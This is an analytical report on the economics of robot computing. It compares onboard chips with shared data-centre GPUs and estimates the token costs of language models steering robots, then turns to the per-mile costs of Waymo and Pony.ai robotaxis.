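By Jiang and colleagues' figures, Nvidia's B100 GPU can do about 219 calculations in the time it takes to load one byte. Memory therefore limits speed below roughly 219 tokens, and calculation limits it above that.

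| Part of the model | Tokens per robot | Limit on a B100 | Benefit from batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA action expert | 50 | Memory | Large, up to about four robots |
| VLA vision and language | About 800 | Calculation | Small |
| DreamZero | Thousands | Calculation | Almost none |

DreamZero already keeps the processors fully busy when it serves one robot. A batch of two robots would take twice as long as one, and both robots would have to wait for it to finish, so Chiam and colleagues served the robots one at a time.

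They expect batching to work much better for VLAs, with total output rising almost in proportion to the number of robots. That is probably too optimistic. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the action expert accounts for only 29% of π0's running time on a B100. Even if batching cut that part's running time to zero, total output would rise by only about 40%.

Measurements show a somewhat larger gain. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, ran π0.5, another VLA from Physical Intelligence, on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. One request took 63 milliseconds and a batch of four took 158, which is 1.6 times as fast as serving them separately. Batching four requests gave a much larger speedup, 3.6 times, for a language model of the kind a robot might use for planning, because such a model writes its answer one token at a time.

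A GPU can still serve many VLA robots without batching, because the models are small. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a B100 could run the π0 model 314 times a second. They treat ten times a second as the minimum for real-time control, so one GPU could serve 31 robots. Their method ignores some delays, and well-tuned software has reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed, so about 25 robots is more realistic.

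### The cost of sharing a server

Chiam and colleagues describe two options: one server with eight B300s shared by 56 robots, or a Thor in each robot. Public prices allow a rough comparison of their costs.

A Thor module costs $4,999 in bulk after a 67% price rise in July, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. The retailer Exxact has listed an eight-GPU B300 server from $414,755, but recent prices seem to be higher. Ferreira's (2026) *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000, with a midpoint of about $625,000.

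A robot that uses the server still needs a small chip to compress video and run safety checks. The calculation includes $399 for this chip, the price of an 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano, but leaves out the costs of the network, the building and electricity.

| Arrangement | Computing per robot | Share of a $27,300 G1's price | Share of a $200,000 Digit's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Thor in each robot | $5,000 | 18% | 2.5% |
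| Seven robots per GPU, $415,000 server | $7,800 | 29% | 4% |
| Seven robots per GPU, $625,000 server | $11,600 | 42% | 6% |
| Two GPUs per robot, $625,000 server | $157,000 | 574% | 78% |

At seven robots per GPU, the shared server costs more upfront than the Thors. It becomes cheaper above about 11 robots per GPU at the lower server price and 17 at the higher one. With a VLA that allows 25 robots per GPU, the server would be cheaper at either price. These thresholds may rise, as *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that large customers will pay more from early 2027 because of memory costs. Thor prices may also change, and Nvidia plans cheaper, less powerful versions for the same period, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules*.

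The hourly comparison can give a different result because a server may outlast the robots. The next table assumes that the server lasts five years and runs whenever the robots are on shift. As before, the G1 works for 4,000 hours over its life, with cooling breaks, and Digit works for about 31,000. Each GPU serves seven robots at a time.

| Cost per working hour | G1 | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Thor in the robot | $1.25 | $0.16 |
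| Share of a B300 server, plus the small onboard chip | $0.47–$0.66 | $0.25–$0.37 |
| Robot body and service or maintenance | $8.90 | About $13 |

For the G1, sharing a data-centre GPU costs about half as much as giving each robot its own Thor chip. If the Thor is discarded when its robot wears out, its cost is spread over only two years, while the server can go on to serve later robots. G1s also spend up to half of each shift cooling down, so 14 of them can share a GPU if they take turns. Sharing would save much less if the owner moved each Thor into a new robot. For Digit, an onboard chip is cheaper than sharing.

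Renting is less attractive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $10.85 an hour for a B300 in late November, or $1.55 for each of seven robots sharing it. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists an eight-GPU server from $40,228 a month. That is 98 cents per robot-hour if the robots work around the clock, but over $2 if they work two shifts.

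These comparisons also leave out the difference in capability between the two arrangements. Pohland and colleagues found that a Thor took 19 seconds for one DreamZero inference, so it would have to run a smaller model. A company that needs a robot to handle unfamiliar tasks might pay more for a shared server.

### Robots' demand for wafers and memory

Robots currently use few advanced chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that making a million Jetson-class chips in 2030 would take only about 10,000 wafers, a tiny number compared with data-centre demand. They expect robots to strain supply only once they need tens of millions of chips a year.

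Robot makers could still have trouble getting chips before then. Thor competes for wafers with Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs because both use the same TSMC manufacturing process, and its successors will probably compete with newer GPUs. Nvidia's gross margin percentage is in the mid-to-high 70s on a Blackwell GPU and the mid-60s on a Jetson module, so the company has little reason to prioritise robots.

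Chiam and colleagues estimate that sharing a GPU uses fewer wafers than onboard chips when more than about seven robots share it, and less memory when more than about five do. The DreamZero test therefore uses about as many wafers as onboard chips would, and somewhat less memory. A robot with two GPUs of its own would use as much advanced silicon as about 14 Thor chips.

The break-even point for cost is higher, at 11 to 17 robots per GPU. Nvidia's larger margin on data-centre GPUs probably explains part of the difference, and the server's price also covers ordinary processors, storage and cooling. The lower thresholds would matter more if chips became so scarce that robot makers could not buy enough at a reasonable price.

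Memory could run short before wafers do. Each Thor has 128 gigabytes, so a million of them would have as much memory as about 440,000 B300s. Thor uses a type of memory that is also found in phones and is cheaper than HBM. But memory makers are using most of their new capacity for HBM, so phone and robot makers have to compete for the rest.

### Measurements on real robots

Pohland and colleagues at Berkeley and Microsoft published their measurements in March 2026. They used a $25,000 Stretch 3 robot, a $2,000 TurtleBot and a pair of $300 arms, and ran DreamZero on recorded video. They compared onboard Jetson chips with two smaller computers nearby and an A100 in the cloud, repeating each robot task 20 times.

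| Job | A100 in the cloud | Thor onboard | 32 GB Orin onboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a labelled map from 30 seconds of video | Fastest | 59% longer | 383% longer |
| Finding out whether a door is open | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s |
| Avoiding a hidden obstacle | 100% success | 100% | 100% |
| Passing a roll of tape between arms and boxing it | 80% success | 80% | 30% |
| One DreamZero inference | 6.2 s | 19.3 s | Does not fit |

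Thor was good enough for most of these jobs. The older Orin failed at the tape task because π0.5 took 440 milliseconds per inference, compared with 144 on Thor, so the arms ran out of movements, stopped and restarted, and often dropped the tape. Orin also had too little memory for the whole set of models, which needs about 50 gigabytes even without DreamZero.

The Stretch robot's battery stores 216 watt-hours, and its motors and sensors draw 30 watts. With a 6-watt onboard computer that only sends data, the robot would run for 6 hours. A large onboard GPU could drain the battery up to 160% faster, which would cut the running time to about 2.3 hours.

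The effect is smaller for a humanoid with a larger battery. One with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and a body that draws 300 watts would run for 4.7 hours with a Thor at full power and 6.2 hours with a 25-watt board for offloading.

Network delays lowered success rates in some tests. When the model controlling the arms ran on a small computer nearby, an extra delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way cut success from 80% to 70%. If the researchers again made 20 attempts, the drop is only two successes and could be due to chance. Moving the model to the faster A100 brought success back to 80%, even with the delay. In the obstacle test, the same delay cut success from 100% to 80%.

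Bandwidth may be a tighter limit for a large fleet. Three cameras on the arms sent about 100 megabits a second without loss of quality. At that rate, 56 robots would need 5.6 gigabits a second, ten times the upload speed that Jiang and colleagues assume for Wi-Fi 6. Compression cut the stream to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, but accuracy fell by up to nearly 20%. Even at 12 megabits each, 56 robots would need 672 megabits a second, which still exceeds the assumed speed, so a warehouse would need several access points that do not interfere with one another.

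Running different jobs on the same GPU can also slow them down. When the A100 made maps while it controlled the arms, the arms' model became 75% slower under the GPU's normal scheduling. Reserving 90% of the GPU for the arms reduced the slowdown to 3%, but each map frame took 261% longer. This can be a sensible trade, since waiting a few seconds for a map is usually fine. Four robots with the same VLA shared the A100 more easily, with a delay only about 10% longer than if each had its own Thor.

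The results favour onboard chips for robots that work outdoors or move through places with poor reception, if a small model is enough. A GPU in the same building suits a fleet with good Wi-Fi, small batteries or a large model. A distant data centre is better for maps and plans, which can arrive a few seconds late.

Jiang and colleagues are more positive about offloading in general. In their calculations, even a consumer graphics card reached over Wi-Fi is faster than a Thor, except when the robot has a slow mobile connection or the data centre is far away. But their model covers speed and does not include lost accuracy or a crowded network. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects both arrangements to survive. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with Patel, he predicts cheap robots that rely on outside computing and more expensive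 ones with onboard chips for places where connections are unreliable.

### If robot models grow tenfold

Jiang and colleagues calculated how often different chips could run larger versions of π0:

| Weights | Thor | Consumer GPU (RTX 4090) | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19 per second | 32 per second | 314 per second |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 74 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | Does not fit | 40 |
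| 81.3 billion | Does not fit | Does not fit | 9.6 |

A model's running time grows roughly in proportion to its size, so a VLA with 27 billion weights would run less than twice a second on a Thor, too slowly for real-time control. A B100 could serve about three robots at ten inferences a second each, compared with 31 robots for the original model. If a B300 performed the same, each robot's share of a $625,000 server would rise from $2,500 to $26,000, almost the price of a G1.

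A WAM ten times the size of DreamZero would need about 1.4 GPUs for each working robot, which would cost around $112,000. One inference might take about two seconds on a single GPU, longer than the movement it covers, so several GPUs would have to share the work. The hourly compute cost would be about $5.60 for a G1 and $3.60 for a Digit, still less than the cost of either body.

Some evidence suggests that larger WAMs perform better. On easy pick-and-place tasks, a version of DreamZero with 14 billion weights completed 50% of the work, compared with 21% for one with 5 billion. Ye and colleagues' VLAs, trained on the same data, completed none of it at either size. Two sizes are too few to show how far the improvement would continue, but the result gives developers a reason to enlarge WAMs, the more expensive kind of model.

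Better chips and algorithms would offset the extra cost over time. If calculations per dollar double every two to two and a half years, chips alone would take seven or eight years to offset a tenfold increase in model size. If algorithms also double in efficiency every year, the two together would take a little over two years. If models grew faster than that, the cost of computing per robot would rise.

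Chiam and colleagues claim that most capital will have to go into robots and factories. Today's prices support this for a DreamZero fleet with seven robots per GPU. Fifty-six G1s cost about $1.5 million and their server costs about $0.4 to $0.6 million, while 56 Digits cost $11.2 million. The claim is weaker for robots that need to react quickly, since two B300s cost several times as much as a G1.

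It is also weaker for very cheap robots. Levine says that research robot arms cost $30,000 when he started his Berkeley laboratory, and that Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000 per arm. A Thor costs eight times as much as the pair of $300 arms in Pohland and colleagues' study.

Chiam and colleagues base the claim partly on the need to fit a model onto affordable onboard hardware, but running the model in a data centre removes much of that restriction. Developing models also takes capital: Unitree, for example, plans to spend more of the money from its share sale on AI models than on robot bodies and its new factory combined.

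## A general-purpose language model steering a robot

DreamZero and π0 learned to control robots by training on recordings of robots at work. A company can instead connect its robot to a general-purpose language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, and pay by the token as it would for a coding agent.

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares a general-purpose language model steering a robot to a puppeteer. An internet-connected robot would need no new sensors, motors or onboard chips, and each improvement to the model would reach every connected robot at once. The robot's owner would pay for inference at a software company's list prices, which are much higher than the cost of a seventh of a GPU.

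### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a July study for Anthropic, tested twelve language models on a range of simulated robots. These included a robot arm, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the Unitree G1 humanoid. The researchers compared four methods of control:

| Method | What the model does | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each motor force or arm movement | Completed 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks with the arm; never stood the G1 up |
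| Writing a controller | Writes a Python program that runs the motors | The best models balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds; none stood the G1 up |
| Training a controller | Sets the goals for a small neural network and trains it | Newer models did better, but none stood the G1 up |
| Using a pretrained policy | Gives commands to a network that can already walk or grasp | Completed simple navigation tasks and many more arm tasks |

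Direct control fails partly because language models are slow. A legged robot needs new joint commands about 83 times a second, but the models could respond only once every 2.5 to 5 seconds even without reasoning first, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

The researchers paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command, so that slow responses would not affect the results. The models still failed to control the humanoid, which has 29 joints to coordinate and falls over after small mistakes, so faster chips alone would not have solved the problem.

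The researchers let the arm's simulator run without pauses because an arm bolted to a table cannot fall over. With the arm, the models had trouble judging positions. On ten of the tasks, a cursor that reported the distance to any point in the camera image raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at direct arm control, from 6% to 32%.

Adding a language model to a working robot model can also make the robot perform worse. On 40 familiar tasks, a vision-language-action model (VLA) did worse with any of the language models supervising it than it did alone, because they often overrode its good movements. On three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all, the strongest language models completed some. A company would therefore get little from a language model on routine work, but might want one for unfamiliar jobs.

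### What newer models can do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it was much better at direct control. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm, which cost about $150 according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026). In other tests, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

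In these tests, ordinary software usually controls the robot's joints, while the model chooses where to move. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a setup where Astra chooses a target for the gripper up to 20 centimetres away. The software then moves the arm towards it in steps of at most one centimetre, usually taking up to ten steps before Astra looks again.

Astra soon overtook specialised models on some tests. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks it above all 40 public robot models on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, although it succeeded in only 22% of 2,100 trials.

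Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models in November on a simulated G1. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Out of 100 attempts each, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, in 41.

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Housework was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

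Real humanoids have done some housework with more help. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT Astra directed a G1 humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before. The model chose from a library of ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start.

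### The limits set by delay

Isola names slow thinking and slow internet connections as sources of delay. Slow thinking adds far more. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a response to one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without reasoning and 15 to 60 seconds with extensive reasoning. A round trip to a data centre takes perhaps a tenth of a second at most on a good connection, so moving the model closer to the robot would hardly reduce the delay.

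机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra was too slow to control a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, so the attempt lasted only five seconds.

Waiting also costs money, about 2.5 cents for a ten-second pause at the $8.90 an hour estimated earlier for a G1. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation, and the model succeeded in 92% of 800 episodes. It averaged 9.5 calls and 39 cents of tokens per episode, or about 4 cents per call. If each call took 5 to 15 seconds, inference would cost $10 to $30 for each hour the model was working.

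### Todd's estimate from January 2025

Todd made an early comparison between the cost of a robot's body and the cost of a language model to run it, using o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. A person can take in or produce about 300 tokens of text a minute. Todd allowed ten times as many for video and for checking the work:

> 300 × 10 × 60 = 180,000 tokens an hour

At o1's price, these cost about $10. For the body, Todd assumed a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years:

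> $10,000 / (3 × 8,760) = $0.38 an hour, or about $0.40

Inference therefore cost 25 times as much as the body. But Todd expected more efficient algorithms to cut the cost of inference threefold each year, which would bring it below 2 cents an hour after six years.

The crossover is the point at which inference becomes as cheap as the body. If the price of inference falls by a factor of *r* each year, its cost after *t* years is the starting cost divided by *r* to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the cost of the body and solving for *t* gives:

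> crossover time in years = ln(inference cost / body cost) / ln(yearly price fall)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With Todd's costs, a threefold and a 13-fold yearly fall give:

> ln(10 / 0.40) / ln(3) = 3.22 / 1.10 = 2.9 years
>
> ln(10 / 0.40) / ln(13) = 3.22 / 2.56 = 1.3 years

The first would put the crossover at the end of 2027. The second, which uses Epoch AI's rate for a fixed capability, would put it in the spring of 2026.

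Because of the logarithm, an error in the starting costs shifts the crossover date relatively little. If the robot needs twice as many tokens as Todd assumed, the crossover comes about seven and a half months later at the threefold rate and a little over three months later at the 13-fold rate.

The formula also holds the price of the body fixed. If robot prices halved every year while inference prices fell threefold, the gap would narrow only 1.5-fold a year, and the crossover would take almost eight years. If inference prices fell 13-fold a year instead, it would take 1.7 years.

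One weakness of the estimate is that it compares costs from different dates. The $10 was a January 2025 price, but the $10,000 robot was a forecast for a much larger industry. Todd estimated that a humanoid cost about $100,000 at the time, or $3.80 an hour on the same working schedule. At that price, the crossover would have taken less than a year even at the threefold rate.

### The same sum at today's prices

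Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. Todd's 180,000 tokens would cost $7.20 if they were all output, or $1.44 if they were all new input. Both are less than the $8.90 an hour that a G1 costs at today's price, so by this calculation the crossover has already happened.

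That is mostly because a real G1 costs much more per hour than the robot Todd imagined. The G1 costs $27,300 and works about 4,000 hours over its life, while Todd assumed $10,000 and 26,000 hours, or about 40 cents an hour. $7.20 an hour would still be 18 times the cost of Todd's robot.

The token count is also far too low for a robot that has to keep looking at its surroundings. Suppose the model receives one image every five seconds. Each image and its accompanying data take 1,000 tokens, and the model replies with 100. An hour then has 720 calls:

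> new images: 720 × 1,000 × $8 per million = $5.76
>
> replies: 720 × 100 × $40 per million = $2.88

The software also has to resend the history at every call, as it does for a coding agent. Over an hour this adds about 285 million tokens, which cost $114 even at the cached price. If the software starts a new history every three minutes, the resent tokens fall to about 14 million an hour, which cost $5.54.

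| One hour of steering a robot | Inference | Compared with a G1's body |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's 180,000 tokens, all output | $7.20 | 0.8 times |
| An image every 5 seconds, new history every 3 minutes | $14 | 1.6 times |
| An image every 5 seconds, full history | $123 | 14 times |
| Measured on real robots, hardest tasks | $230 | 26 times |

Discarding most of the history may do little harm. In the arm tests, Berman and colleagues kept only the first 10 turns and the last 6 or 12. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, did significantly worse, and some models improved. A robot that has to remember where it put something an hour ago would need notes or stored images, which are much smaller than the full history.

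The last row of the table comes from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a November report by Playground, which ranks robot models. On the hardest tasks of a benchmark with real robots, the best language model succeeds about one time in ten. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs $11.50 in tokens, or $230 an hour. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115.

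For $115, an employer could pay the warehouse worker in the earlier examples for almost four hours. The $230 an hour is 26 times the hourly cost of a G1's body, almost exactly Todd's original ratio. If the price of inference falls 13-fold a year, the crossover is again 1.3 years away. If it falls threefold a year, the crossover is three years away, and if it falls roughly twofold a year, as Zhu measured for the whole market, the crossover is 4.4 years away.

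### If operators keep buying the newest model

All these crossover times assume that the operator keeps using a model of today's ability as it gets cheaper. If an operator had done that since January 2025, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would have cut Todd's $10 to about 8 cents by now. But the operator would have a model no better than o1, which would probably be useless for this work. Even Claude Opus 4, released several months after o1, had the lowest overall score in Berman and colleagues' tests.

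An operator who switched to OpenAI's best model whenever a new one came out would have seen the cost of 180,000 output tokens fall only from $10 to $7.20 in 22 months, or about 1.2-fold a year. At that rate, inference that costs $230 an hour would take 18 years to become as cheap as a G1's body.

A good reason to keep switching models is that newer ones can be much better at controlling robots. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model could also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

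A higher success rate makes each completed task cheaper even if token prices don't change. Playground projects that if the pace of progress since September continues for another year, the best model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about $12 and three minutes each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them, and a completed task would cost around $46.

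The $12 projection is based on only three months of rapid progress, and most of the gain came from two models released within eight days. Savings from fewer failures are also limited, because once a model succeeds nine times in ten, they can reduce the cost by at most another tenth. The robot would still use $230 of inference an hour, and further savings would have to come from cheaper tokens or from using fewer of them.

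A cheaper model can be the better choice if failures do little damage. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. If an attempt with Astra costs $11.50 and Sol uses as many tokens, then at the success rates from the simulated G1 test, a completed task would cost about $19 with Astra and $7 with Sol. But Sol fails more often, so Astra would be cheaper overall if each failure cost more than about $15, for example in broken dishes or a person's time.

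### Using fewer tokens

Robot software can greatly change how many tokens a task needs. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) describes an October Nvidia study that ran GPT-6 Astra in two ways on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks. The more elaborate method succeeded 74.8% of the time, but each success took 30.9 million tokens and cost $36.40. That is as many tokens as Todd allowed for 172 hours of work.

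The simpler method, which sent each request without the history, succeeded 66.3% of the time at $1.96 per task. Over 100 attempts, the elaborate method would produce eight or nine more successes, and each extra success would cost about $300. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also finds diminishing returns on RoboLab, where ten times the budget raised Astra's success rate from 57.1% to 69.2%.

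Better software can sometimes save tokens without losing accuracy. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens after a change to the interface between GPT-6 Astra and the robot. If that saving carried over to real robots, it would lower a cost of $230 an hour to about $80. The experiment used only simulations, with one run per task.

Steering a real robot can cost less than it did in Playground's hardest tasks. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot that had to put a named object in the correct container. Astra succeeded in 90% of scenes at about $5 per attempt, compared with 30% for a conventional program that Astra had written. The program failed mostly on awkwardly shaped objects, because its designer has to anticipate every case. But once written, it doesn't need a language model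 to choose each movement.

An operator could therefore use a conventional program or a small robot model for routine work and call the language model only when something unexpected happens. At $230 an hour, the language model could steer a G1 for about 2.3 minutes of every hour before its tokens cost more than the robot's body.

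## Robotaxis

Driverless taxis already work roughly as a robot that occasionally uses a language model might. A driving model runs in the car and handles almost everything, and a person at a remote desk helps when the car gets stuck. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had given more than 20 million rides by February. Makers of humanoid robots have no comparable record. Robotaxi companies also have to report to regulators and stock exchanges, although some of the most quoted costs still come from analysts.

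### What the car costs

Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, is an electric van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Waymo fits the sensors and computers in Arizona. The Ojai replaces the Jaguar I-PACE, Waymo's main vehicle since 2020. The base-car prices and Morgan Stanley's totals below come from The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*, and the price of the driving kit comes from newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026).

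| | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base car | $75,000 | $38,000 | Press reports |
| Sensors and computer | More than twice the Ojai's | Under $20,000 | Waymo's statement |
| Whole vehicle | $200,000 | $125,000 | Morgan Stanley's estimate |

The Ojai's parts add up to $58,000 at most, which leaves at least $67,000 of Morgan Stanley's $125,000 estimate unexplained. The United States charges a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, but Waymo imports stripped-down bodies worth $10,000 to $20,000, so the tariff adds no more than $20,000. Shipping and the work in Arizona must also add to the cost, but the vehicle's true cost could still be well below $125,000.

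About half of the $75,000 that Morgan Stanley estimates Waymo has saved comes from the cheaper base car. The driving kit also became cheaper, partly because it has fewer parts. The Ojai has 13 cameras, down from 29, along with four lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and six radars. According to Waymo (2026), each new 17-megapixel camera costs the same as a traditional automotive camera. Waymo does not report separate costs for the kit's sensors and computer.

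Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor, has disclosed that its seventh-generation kit, launched in 2025, cost 70% less than the sixth. According to The Robot Report, the cost of the computer fell 80% and that of the solid-state lidar fell 68%.

These percentages also allow a guess at the computer's share of the kit. Call its share of the old kit's cost *s*, and suppose that everything else fell by 68%, like the lidar:

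> 0.80 × s + 0.68 × (1 − s) = 0.70
>
> s = 0.02 / 0.12 = 17%

The computer's share of the kit's cost would then have fallen from 17% to 11%. If the cost of the other parts fell by only 60% on average, the computer's share would have fallen from half to a third.

The 80% saving may have come from lower chip prices or a simpler computer around the chips. Faster chips may not explain much of it, because the sixth generation already used Nvidia's Orin chips, according to *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*, and the seventh uses four of them.

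Pony.ai expects its 2027 robotaxi to cost less than 230,000 yuan ($34,000) in China, including the base car and the kit, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). That is less than the starting price of a Chinese-made Tesla Model 3 and about a quarter of Morgan Stanley's estimate for the Ojai. The figure is a target, since Pony.ai has not yet delivered the car.

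Tesla uses cameras alone in its limited service in Austin, which saves the whole cost of lidar. Competitors criticise this as less safe.

### The cost of a mile

Waymo's operations in California are the easiest to cost because the state publishes the company's mileage. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles and completed 4.08 million rides there between July and September. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. A fleet of 2,100 cars would have averaged about 172 miles and 21 rides per car per day. The true averages are somewhat lower because the fleet estimates are minimums.

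Waymo has not said how long an Ojai should last. Pony.ai designs its robotaxis for 10 years or 600,000 kilometres (373,000 miles), according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). At 172 miles a day, a car would reach that distance in about six years.

Other costs have to be assumed, since even Pony.ai's quarterly results don't list energy, cleaning, depots or remote assistance separately. The table's depot figure is an assumed $70 a day, which would pay for a parking space and two hours of work at the warehouse worker's $30.50 an hour.

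| Cost | Basis | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, including the computer | Morgan Stanley's $125,000 over 373,000 miles | 34 |
| Cleaning, repairs and depot | Assumed $70 a day | 41 |
| Energy | Assumed 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile at 25 cents | 10 |
| Insurance | 40% of an assumed $10,000 a year for an ordinary taxi | 6 |
| Remote assistance | California's count of stops, with assumed staff time | 2 |
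| Total | | 93 |

The 40% figure for insurance comes from Pony.ai's third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), which report that insuring a seventh-generation robotaxi now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. An American insurer might charge Waymo more or less than that.

Remote assistance requires few staff. Waymo's staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If each case took two minutes, the work would keep an average of 2.4 people busy at any moment. Staff also spend time waiting for calls, so if they are busy a fifth of the time, Waymo would need about 12 people on duty for 2,100 cars. This estimate excludes customer service and the crews who collect stranded cars.

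The onboard computer is cheap too. If it makes up between 11% and a third of a $20,000 kit, as in the Pony.ai calculation, it costs $2,200 to $6,700, or one to two cents a mile.

At an average speed of 15 miles an hour, 93 cents a mile is $14 per hour of driving, close to the $13 an hour for a Digit on Agility's planned schedule. A human driver at $30.50 an hour would cost $2.03 a mile, excluding the car, so even a $125,000 taxi can make sense. But most of Waymo's cars in August were still Jaguars, which at $200,000 each raise the total to $1.13 a mile.

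Waymo earns no fare on miles driven without a rider, which made up 47.9% of its miles in California, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Spreading the cost of these empty miles over the miles with passengers raises it from 93 cents per mile to $1.79 per passenger mile, or about $7.60 for the average ride of 4.25 miles. At the earlier share of empty miles, a passenger mile would have cost $1.58. The difference of 21 cents is about twice what the driving kit costs per passenger mile, so one quarter of less efficient dispatching can outweigh years of savings on sensors and chips.

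By an outside estimate, Waymo takes in $350 million a year, or about $13 a ride at the 500,000 rides a week that The Next Web reports. If each ride cost Waymo $7.60, it would have roughly $150 million a year left over. But Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter alone. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's share of that loss, but research and expansion into new cities must still cost Waymo far more than running the taxis.

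Pony.ai's accounts have the same pattern. In Guangzhou and Shenzhen, the company's revenue per vehicle covers the costs it assigns to that vehicle. 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) points out that those costs exclude research, the start-up period in new cities and expansion abroad. Pony.ai spent $60.1 million on research in the third quarter and ended it with 2,768 robotaxis. At that rate, research comes to $87,000 per robotaxi a year, more than twice the planned price of the 2027 car, although some of the research is for the company's trucks.

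### Why the computer stays in the car

A car at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres a second. If software in a data centre were driving it and the connection dropped for half a second, the car would travel about 15 metres without new instructions. Waymo therefore runs its driving system entirely onboard, where the system makes decisions within milliseconds, according to the company's *A look under our trunk* (2026). Remote staff can work over a network because their advice is much less urgent than braking.

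The cameras also produce too much data to send. If all 13 had 17 megapixels and took 10 images a second at 12 bits per pixel, the raw stream would be:

> 13 × 17 million × 10 × 12 = 26.5 billion bits a second

Even compressed 100-fold, the data would come to 265 megabits a second per car. The 1,200 cars in San Francisco would upload about 320 gigabits a second over the mobile network. Compression could also blur the distant pedestrians that the expensive camera is meant to detect.

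Onboard inference requires buying more computing power than an average drive needs. Waymo's computer works like two independent engines that normally share the work, and if one fails, the other takes over. It also serves a single car, so it gains little from batching. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) notes that the computer has to fit in the trunk and run off the car's battery. A computer that drew one kilowatt would use 0.07 kilowatt-hours per mile at 15 miles an hour, a sixth of the energy assumed above.

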